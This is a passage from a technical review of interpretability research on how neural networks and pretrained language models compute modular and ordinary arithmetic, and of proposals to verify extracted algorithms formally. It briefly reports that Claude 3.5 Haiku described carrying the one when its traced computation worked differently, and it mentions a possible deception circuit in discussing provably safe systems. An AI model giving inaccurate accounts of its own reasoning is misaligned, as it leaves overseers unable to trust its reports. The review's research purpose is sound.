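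Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a standard training technique that steadily shrinks the weights. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which Varma and colleagues explain grokking as competition between the two circuits. From this explanation, Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise after grokking.

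*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation of why the general solution comes late. Early in training, a network can behave much like a kernel model, which combines fixed features instead of learning new ones, and the paper shows that such models have great difficulty with modular addition. Networks that generalise well exist, and regularised training can find them once the network stops behaving like a kernel model. Changing the scale of the initial weights removed the delay between memorising and generalising, but the network also took longer to generalise.

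Calculating the two measurements requires the frequencies from the finished network, and neither measurement predicts when the jump will come.

### The clock and the pizza

Circles in the embedding do not prove that a network uses the angle-addition identities. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another algorithm that starts from the same circles. They call the algorithm described above the clock. In the alternative, the pizza, the network averages the two embedding vectors, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. At frequency k, the midpoint is

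cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2) )

Its direction depends on half the sum, up to a reversal of sign, and its length depends on the difference between a and b. The network still has to double the angle and get rid of the sign. It can do both approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| never differs from cos 2t by more than 0.17. Absolute values are easy for a feed-forward block whose fixed curve sets negative numbers to zero, because |x| is the sum of that curve applied to x and to −x. The score for candidate c is then approximately

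|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The pizza's scores therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are. In addition modulo 7, the pairs (5, 4) and (6, 3) both sum to 2, and at frequency 1 the clock gives both a margin of 0.38. The pizza gives (5, 4) a margin of 0.34 but (6, 3) only 0.08, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. At frequency 2, 6 and 3 are close together, so the second circle compensates for the first.

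Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention and used the clock algorithm. In the other, they fixed the attention to always weight the inputs equally, which removed the network's means of multiplying. When they kept only one circle from the second network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its output scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The network then got 32.8% of the answers right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b.

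A formula can explain 75% of the variance without being the one the network uses. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance, because the two differ only by a factor that depends on a − b. A sparse Fourier spectrum doesn't distinguish them either. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by grouping inputs by a − b, and by checking whether small changes to the two embeddings had the same effect on the output, as they do under the pizza formula.

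They then varied how far the attention could depart from equal weighting. Networks with little freedom used the pizza algorithm, and above a fairly sharp threshold they switched to the clock algorithm. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

Many of the networks in these experiments used neither algorithm. Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular only if its main components were almost perfect waves. About 34% of their one-layer transformers met this standard, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study. The trigonometric algorithm is therefore well established for particular training runs, but not every small transformer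 trained on modular addition learns it.

### Permutations and the search for one algorithm

Modular addition is a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can be undone. The ways to rearrange a list of five items also form a group, with 120 elements, but the order in which the rearrangements are applied matters. If networks handled both groups in the same way, interpretability researchers could hope for general rules instead of a new analysis for every task.

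*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over how networks compute group operations. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks represent each group element as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which would make the rotations used for modular addition a special case. In 2024, Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and reported circuits built from cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. In addition modulo 6, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. McCracken and colleagues treat the second result as refuting the first, but *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) still lists matrices and cosets as alternative accounts of permutation networks.

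Yildirim's experiment suggests that the two kinds of task need different treatment. He forced every vector in the residual stream to have length 1, so that only its direction could carry information, and similarly bounded the output scores. On modular addition and multiplication, accuracy on training and unseen data then rose together, without the delay. On permutations of five items, the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but no run generalised within the training time.

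He also found that equal attention removed the delay on modular arithmetic. This fits poorly with his description of the pizza algorithm as relying heavily on memorisation, because Zhong and colleagues found that algorithm under equal attention.

McCracken and colleagues propose a single abstract algorithm that covers the clock, pizza and coset circuits. It is modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

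A prime modulus has no such factors, but a wave can still narrow down the answer approximately. In the table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, while frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. The members of {2, 5, 6} are next to each other, in the order 5, 2, 6, when we count around the seven numbers in steps of 4. They also use approximate cosets to explain how hidden units combine the two inputs, which the earlier analysis had not settled.

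They prove that, for idealised waves with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically. They replaced the hidden units in networks of one to four layers with fitted waves, often without losing accuracy. Deeper transformers, however, needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

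A feed-forward network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used every available frequency, about half the modulus in number. Adding either an embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why, and suspect they may have missed something important about what these networks learn.

The abstract algorithm is a real pattern, but it describes less than the formulas do. A researcher can use it to predict that a network will use a few waves, each selecting a set of candidates, but not whether the network will do poorly when its inputs are on opposite sides of a circle. To predict errors, the researcher would still have to find out whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. This supports the weaker kind of universality that Barez and colleagues describe, in which networks share patterns of computation. The extension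 to groups between modular addition and permutations remains a conjecture.

### Multiplication in the wrong basis

Modular multiplication long seemed harder to explain than addition. Transformers grok it too, but earlier studies reported that the models' embeddings contained waves of every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order before looking for waves.

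When p is prime, the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are all powers of a single number, called a generator. With p = 7, we can use 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent of a number is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we look up their logarithms, 2 and 3, and add them to get 5. In the table, the number with logarithm 5 is 5, which is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Logarithms wrap around at p − 1, here 6, so multiplication modulo 7 becomes addition modulo 6. A network can therefore use the trigonometric algorithm on the logarithms.

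Such a network's embedding would look irregular with the numbers in their usual order. For example, a cosine wave that completes one turn over the six logarithms from 0 to 5 has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 when listed by logarithm. Listed for the numbers 1 to 6 in order, the values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which no longer form a single smooth wave.

Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, using the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. He measured how concentrated the embedding's frequencies were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when very few dominate. The coefficient was 0.07 with the numbers in their ordinary order and 0.58 with them ordered by their discrete logarithms. In the logarithmic order, only frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out, and 496 of the 512 hidden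 units had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency. No units did in the ordinary order.

An independent result supports the choice of basis. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) studied multiplication modulo 97 and found that, with the numbers in logarithmic order, the three leading directions in its analysis all settled on one frequency. The average concentration rose 2.7-fold. In the control, the same reordering reduced the concentration for addition to 20% to 30% of its original value, so reordering does not by itself create sparse frequencies.

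Nguyen's short workshop paper gives good evidence that the embedding is built from discrete logarithms, but it reports no ablations, so the evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker than for addition. An easy test would be to remove frequency 47, the only one of the four that distinguishes an answer c from its negative, 113 − c. The logarithms of the two differ by 56, so frequencies 2, 8 and 56 give them exactly the same score. If the account is right, the network should no longer be able to tell them apart without frequency 47.

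The pattern appeared for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of random seeds when the modulus was 113. It is unclear what the other networks learned.

### Modular arithmetic in KAN form

Discrete logarithms were not new to this field. In 2024, Doshi and colleagues had already found them in weights derived by hand for multiplication, as Nguyen acknowledges. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, also used them to write the operation in the form behind KANs:

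x_1 ∘ x_2 = ψ( φ(x_1) + φ(x_2) )

Here ∘ stands for modular addition or multiplication, φ turns a number into an angle, and ψ turns the total back into a number. For multiplication, φ takes the discrete logarithm first. Because related operations can share φ, Park and colleagues reused an embedding learned on one operation when training on another, and the second network grokked sooner. The experiments used transformers, so the paper shows that the theorem can describe modular arithmetic, but not that a trained KAN would yield the formula.

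A KAN can also represent the trigonometric score easily. If a, b and c enter as ordinary numbers, linear edges can form w_k(a + b − c) at one node per frequency, and a cosine on each outgoing edge completes the score. But learning those cosines as splines could be difficult. With p = 113, a + b − c ranges from −112 to 224, and at frequency 52 the cosine would complete about 155 cycles over that range. The spline would need hundreds of intervals, compared with two in the language model that Alves and Vicente audited.

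*can kan grok*, an unreviewed code repository, compares KANs with ordinary feed-forward networks trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. All 20 KAN runs grokked. They were about twice as fast as the ordinary networks on addition and 12 times as fast on multiplication, and their timing varied less between seeds. These results don't show whether the curves are readable. Nobody seems to have published a formula extracted from a KAN trained on modular arithmetic, though one may exist.

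### What took the place of readable edges

The transformer's architecture was ordinary, but the task made its embedding readable, much as a KAN's edges are. The network looks up each input in a table, so every coordinate of the embedding is a function of one variable, defined at 113 points. A researcher can plot that function against the input *a* and recognise a wave. A language model also has an embedding table, but most of its tokens have no natural order in which to plot them.

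The task was also small enough for Nanda and colleagues to run the network on every possible input, and simple enough for one circuit to solve. Weight decay played a role similar to that of the sparsity penalties used in training KANs, moving the network from a memorised solution to one with a few strong frequencies. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) simplifies the network further and derives a complete set of weights for modular addition analytically. Such weights provide a planted answer with known steps as well as known outputs.

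The researchers supplied the sines and cosines themselves. They knew that modular addition can be described naturally in terms of rotations, so they tried those functions, just as a KAN user might put them in the library for symbolification. Multiplication shows how much depends on this choice. The waves were present there too, but in the ordinary basis they were as hard to identify as a Bessel function is for a user whose library lacks one.

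Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models will require automation. An automated interpreter that used only the ordinary Fourier transform would have found no sparse frequencies in Nguyen's network. It would have needed to try the discrete logarithm to find them. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows the corresponding change of basis. Arithmetic is a partial exception, since researchers have also found trigonometric features in pretrained language models.

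## Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as modular addition does, so the trigonometric algorithm fits it less well. When a language model adds 15 and 93, a circle with period 10 can encode the answer's last digit, 8, but cannot distinguish 108 from 8. The model also learned to add while learning everything else in its training text, so there is less reason to expect one clean circuit for addition.

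### Rough size and last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They converted each block's output into scores for the possible answers. Some blocks raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that shared the answer's remainder when divided by a particular number, such as all even numbers when the answer was 108. A Fourier transform split these scores into long waves plus a few strong short ones, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

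To test whether the waves mattered, they filtered out either the long ones or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) and measured accuracy again.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the feed-forward blocks made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, but it still got the last digit right. Removing the short waves from attention made it miss by less than 6. So in this model the long waves determine the rough size of the answer, and the short ones determine the exact number.

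The short waves came from pretraining. The same architecture trained on addition from scratch had none and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small trained from scratch reached only 54%, but with pretrained number embeddings held fixed it reached 100% on all five random seeds. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that waves appear in the number representations of many language models, but that models trained only on addition don't always develop them. If an answer spans several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, which produces circles. If the answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the choice of optimiser affects what the model learns.

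Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, seems to divide the work in a similar way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the answer was near 92. Another computed from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the answer ended in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school.

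The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in other kinds of text, including academic citations, where the model has to work out a journal's year from its volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped it for the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. This is good evidence about one feature, but they give no figure for how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain, and they found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also depend on a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement network that can merge several steps into one, so the order of the steps is less certain than the effect of the swap.

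### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed an explicit formula for how models store a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without fine-tuning. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. The formula for the residual stream at the number a is

helix(a) = C B(a)

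B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

where C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that maps the nine terms into the residual stream. The cosines and sines are the terms that the modular-addition network suggested, although its frequencies varied with the random seed and these periods follow the decimal system. The first term, a, is new. Kantamneni and Tegmark added it because GPT-J's number representations vary most along a nearly straight line. The formula needs something like it, because all four periods divide 100 and so 8 and 108 have the same position on every circle.

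Adding 36 and 59 by rotation would mean adding their angles on circles with different periods. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. They add up to 342, the position of 95.

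To test the formula, they used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the activation that the helix predicts for the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the real activation, and a version that kept only the nine directions in which activations vary most. These are GPT-J's results at the best layer for each method:

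| Task | Real activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation for addition and 66% for multiplication by 1.5. For addition, a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect. On three of the tasks, the helix does worse than nine general-purpose directions, so GPT-J's representation of a number probably contains something else that the model uses for those tasks.

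The evidence for the algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the representation. At the end of the prompt, helix(a + b) fits the residual stream well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm. But a model that computed the sum another way and stored it in its usual number format would show the same helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that about 1% of GPT-J's hidden units, 4,587 in total, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts with the rest fixed at their means. Replacing the inputs to these units with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved about 75% of that performance. However, a unit's input is a weighted sum of coordinates of the residual stream, so if the stream contains helices, the input will be made of waves whatever the unit does next. The angle-addition identities also need products, and they say they could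 not isolate that step. The formula is also no longer short, since each unit's fit has 27 adjustable constants, or about 124,000 across all the units, while five constants described all the output scores of the small network.

### Rules in single hidden units

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that none of these models uses a single algorithm for arithmetic. Their prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with operands and answers up to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B. They first found a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that scored 96% on faithfulness, using the same kind of output-based measure as Arora and colleagues.

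They then took the 200 most important hidden units in each of 16 layers and plotted each unit's activity against the two operands. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One unit was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and others were active when an operand was even. The researchers listed these patterns by eye, and a program assigned 91% of the units to at least one of them. The program required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a unit most and the prompts that fit the pattern, so many units probably match their patterns only loosely.

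The ablations are more convincing. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the units for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Silencing units whose rules fit a prompt also did much more damage than silencing the same number whose rules didn't. The researchers call the mechanism a bag of heuristics, in which many independent rules each raise the right answer's score a little.

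The prompts the model got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected errors to come from having too few matching rules. The units contributed slightly less to the right answer on the prompts it got wrong. In Pythia, the rules accumulated gradually during training, with no sign of a sudden switch like the one in grokking. However, the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic well, so a different mechanism might have formed and disappeared before then.

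### Why the two accounts are hard to separate

Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter and consider them part of a more complex mechanism. The disagreement is about whether the periodic parts form one computation, with some error around it, or are just some of the rules in the bag. Finding waves cannot decide this, because a rule about last digits is itself a sum of waves. If m = n − 5, the expression

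( 1 + 2cos(2πm/10) + 2cos(2πm/5) + 2cos(6πm/10) + 2cos(4πm/5) + cos(πm) ) / 10

equals 1 when n ends in 5 and 0 for every other whole number. Its periods are 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, and four of these five are the short periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. They don't list a peak at 10/3, which is slight evidence against exact last-digit rules, but blurred rules might not produce one.

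Wrong answers don't show which account is correct either. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-J with four worked examples, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. A circle with period 10 and the rule "ends in 5" both give 85 and 95 the same score, so either could produce such errors.

A better approach is to check whether the units work together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of numbers from 1 to 100. They found 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's units, that wrote to the part of the residual stream holding the sum. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other hidden units reduced it only to 86%. The other layers ran normally, so these figures describe only one step of Llama's addition.

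The 28 units fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream. Each unit in a group contributes an arrow whose length depends on the unit's activity, and the sum of these arrows points towards the answer. For 18 + 4, the period-5 group's sum points to the position of 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

One unit in that group could support either account. In questions about the time of day, it combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of five with a signal that the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. By itself, this looks like a heuristic. But the unit's vector lies in the same plane as those of the other units with period 5, and together they give an angle. If the units were independent rules, there would be no reason to expect this arrangement. At least in this layer,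 Llama seems to use a trigonometric mechanism built from rule-like units.

The unit can combine the signals because each hidden unit in Llama's gated feed-forward blocks multiplies two weighted sums. This could supply the products in the angle-addition identities. In plain addition, however, both sums in all 28 units depend on both numbers, so the match with the identities is imperfect.

A direct comparison would replace the activity of the same units in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B with two sets of predictions, one from waves and one from rules. Both sets should use the same number of adjustable constants and be tested on pairs of numbers left out of the fitting. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced only the units' inputs, and only with waves, while Nikankin and colleagues removed units without substituting a rule's predictions. Another test would turn the first number's angles forward by half a digit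 and the second number's back by half a digit. If the model adds angles, the changes would cancel and leave the answer the same, whereas rules tuned to whole digits should produce a less certain answer. None of these papers reports either test.

In the closest result, which *Close enough?* (2026) summarises, Štefánik and colleagues predicted a model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed the expected waves. This fits a noisy trigonometric mechanism, but a failed rule earlier in the network could also distort the answer's waves.

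### A circle of months

Llama represents the months of the year on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it uses ordinary addition to work out later months. To find the month six months after August, which is month 8, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, using some of the same 28 units, and later layers convert 14 into February. Someone guided by the modular-addition network would have expected the model to add modulo 12 instead.

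They showed this by patching the part of the residual stream that held the result into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high as correct because numbers 100 apart, such as 14 and 114, share a position on every circle. It never output a month. In 63% of the cases where the model had originally given the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, patching showed that it had still computed the right sum. How the model gets from 14 to February is still unknown.

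The methods from the small network carried over well here. Researchers knew to look for waves, and the analysis that suggested circles also showed that the waves had decimal periods. Llama seems to share part of the small network's mechanism, since it appears to combine angles, but it also has to represent size and convert the sum into a month. To steer the model towards a different sum by changing its waves, Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times as strong, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

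No guarantee carries over from networks built for formula extraction to pretrained language models. All the sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used can be checked by running the model, but their formula reproduces only part of what the model does on those sums and gives little information about longer numbers. Models that read one digit at a time may need a different algorithm. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers digit by digit, and it learned to process the digits in parallel, using different algorithms for different positions.

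## What a recovered algorithm can prove

The claim that formula extraction offers a guarantee could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

| Claim | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A KAN can approximate the function | Some spline KAN comes within 0.01 of the target everywhere | An approximation theorem |
| The formula fits the data | The formula's average error on 1,000 test points is 0.01 | Measurement |
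| The formula equals the network, within a tolerance | The two never differ by more than 0.01 on a stated set of inputs | A proof, or a check of every input |
| The network meets a specification | The network adds correctly for at least 95% of input pairs | A proof, or a check of every input |

Proving that a network closely matches a formula can help to prove that the network meets a specification. Suppose the formula always scores the right answer at least 5 points above every wrong one, and we have proven that the network's scores never differ from the formula's by more than 2. In the worst case, the network scores the right answer 2 points lower and a wrong answer 2 points higher, which leaves a margin of 1. The network therefore always picks the right answer too.

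### The approximation theorem for KANs

The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove is of the first kind. It requires edge functions that can be differentiated k + 1 times with a continuous result, and its full bound on the error of splines of order k on G intervals is

C G^(−k−1+m)

Here m is the number of derivatives included in the error measure, and it can be any whole number from 0 to k. With cubic splines (k = 3), doubling the number of intervals divides the error bound by 16 for the output and by 8 for its slope.

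The proof swaps the smooth functions for splines one layer at a time and adds up the errors. Standard spline theory bounds the error from each swap. The constant C also has to account for how later layers change errors made in earlier ones, so it depends on the representation as well as the function.

The theorem does not help predict whether a researcher will recover the right formula. For inputs between 1 and 2, the product xy equals both ½((x + y)² − x² − y²) and exp(log x + log y). Both representations are smooth, so the theorem guarantees a spline KAN for each, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other.

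A dense transformer with smooth activation functions also meets the smoothness assumption on any bounded range of embeddings. Its attention and normalisation can be written with exponentials, reciprocals, square roots and additions, using squares to form the products. Some enormous spline KAN could therefore imitate the transformer closely, though C might be enormous too. It is not known whether language has a representation small enough to be worth finding.

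### Running verified code instead of the network

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a use for extracted algorithms that would not require proving anything about the network. A neural network first learns a task. An AI system then turns what the network has learned into ordinary code and produces a formal proof that the code meets a specification, which people write with AI help. The code is deployed without the network, on secure hardware that runs code only if its proof passes a check. Such proofs are hard to find but take little computation to check, and one proof checker that the paper mentions is 300 lines of Python.

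They argue that this need not sacrifice performance. In their view, neural networks are powerful because training can improve them in small steps, which helps them learn but doesn't help them run what they have learned. They think language models are far too messy inside to verify formally with ease, so they expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks.

The code replaces the network, so the network doesn't have to be safe and the code doesn't have to match it, which avoids the proxy fidelity problem. If the extraction misses a circuit for deception, that circuit is discarded with the network. If it copies the circuit into the code, an attempt to prove that the code meets a good enough specification should fail.

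Recovered code can replace a network only if it does everything the network is needed for. Five cosines could replace the modular-addition network, and predictions were slightly better with them than without. Michaud and colleagues have extracted whole programs from tiny recurrent networks. But the helix formula reproduces only part of what a language model does on one kind of sum. A developer who wanted a general assistant would have to keep running the network for everything else, so the assistant's safety would depend on computation that nobody had verified.

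The code needn't be short or readable, because a computer checks the proof. Thousands of separate arithmetic rules would do if they worked. However, messy code makes a proof harder to find. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to find long proofs by splitting programs into subroutines and proving each one separately. If a search for a proof of length n takes 2^n steps, two searches with n = 20 take about 2 million steps, while one search for a proof twice as long takes about a trillion. They base this hope on how people organise large programs, but code from a network in which most parts influence one another may not split so neatly.

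They also argue that every true safety property of a finite computer has a proof, so if a property has no proof, a capable adversary could find a way to violate it. They are right that a proof exists for every true property, but the only proof might be to check every state the computer can be in, which nobody could finish. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw.

Tegmark and Omohundro set aside the problem of specifying requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with narrower ones, such as that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. They worry that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control, so they suggest giving the task to a second AI with access to the first one's weights. They also mention letting an inscrutable system keep running if it attaches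 a safety proof to each action it recommends. That would not require extraction, but somebody would still have to define a safe action formally.

### Rebuilding one decision in a GPT-2-sized model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tested the replacement step on one decision, whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. He trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small, using attention and activation functions that a solver can handle, then removed its normalisation layers, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. He replaced the attention heads in the relevant circuit with short programs and adjusted only the weights attached to those programs.

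The solver then verified the three-edge circuit on 1,280 prompts. On every prompt, the circuit agreed with a reference program, and small changes to its final activations could not alter its choice. The correct mark leads by some margin M. Changing every activation by up to ε reduces that margin by at most εD, where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights. The choice therefore stays the same as long as M > εD. For example, if M = 3 and D = 100, each activation can change by any amount less than 0.03. The smallest such limit across the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015.

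Somani stresses that he verified a rebuilt model, not the original. The circuits he found by pruning were nearly exact, but made mistakes on prompts outside the data used to extract them. For the very similar task of choosing a bracket type, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads. In a much smaller model, with 8,000 parameters, he installed a program and retrained the rest. The model recovered its behaviour by bypassing the program.

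The guarantee also covers only which of two quotation marks scores higher, so the model might still score some other token above both. The result is good evidence that a program can take over one decision inside a language model, but the rest of the model remains an unverified network.

### Shortening a proof with an interpretation

The other approach is to prove something about the trained network itself. If the task is small enough, you can run the network on every possible input, which gives a proof without understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the network could shorten the proof.

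The experiment used 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward block, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Each proof in the table gives a lower bound on accuracy, averaged over the 151 networks. The last column gives the number of free parameters that the interpretation leaves unexplained.

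| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check only simplified sequences | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Assume worst cases separately, after averaging | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Assume worst cases separately, without averaging | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The second proof uses about four million times less arithmetic than the first. Because an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, Gross and colleagues can prove that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original sequence. For the sequence 5, 17, 42, 9, the simpler ones also end in 9 and have 42 as their largest number, but each contains only one of 5 and 17. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

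Shorter proofs need more knowledge of the mechanism. Attention rises steeply with the size of a number, so numbers well below the maximum have little effect. A proof can assume the worst case for all of them at once instead of checking each one.

The averaging in the third proof shows how a detail of the interpretation can improve a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of f, which depends on x and y, and g, which depends on y and z. When y = 0, f is 10 and g is −1 or 1, depending on z. When y = 1, f is 0 and g is 9 or 11. The sum is never below 9, but a proof that minimizes each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g. If we know that g depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each y into f. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is −1 or 1, and the bound is 9, which is exact.

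The accuracy of the interpretation also matters. Some of the shorter proofs treat the head's attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks whose scores were closer to this pattern, although the correlation was moderate even where it was clearest (R² = 0.41).

### How unexplained errors accumulate

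Three weight matrices combine to produce those attention scores. Replacing their product with a single pattern causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. The actual errors mostly didn't reinforce one another, but the researchers couldn't assume this in the proof without justifying it.

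Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) expresses it as a recursion. If ε_(l−1) is the error bound after layer l − 1, then

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + δ_l

where K_l is the most that layer l can stretch the difference between two inputs, and δ_l is the new error from describing that layer imperfectly. If δ_l is 0.01 in each of 30 layers and K_l is 1, the final bound is 0.3. If K_l is 2, it is about 10.7 million, whatever the real error happens to be.

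The paper aims to automate proofs that researchers have had to write by hand for each model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that describes several layers at once. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single feed-forward layer but a vacuous one for the whole model. Part of δ_l comes from features that interact inside the same hidden unit. A training penalty on such interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. This makes δ_l easier to bound, but K_l is a property of the original model, so no change to the crosscoder can reduce it.

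### Hidden units as rectangles under a curve

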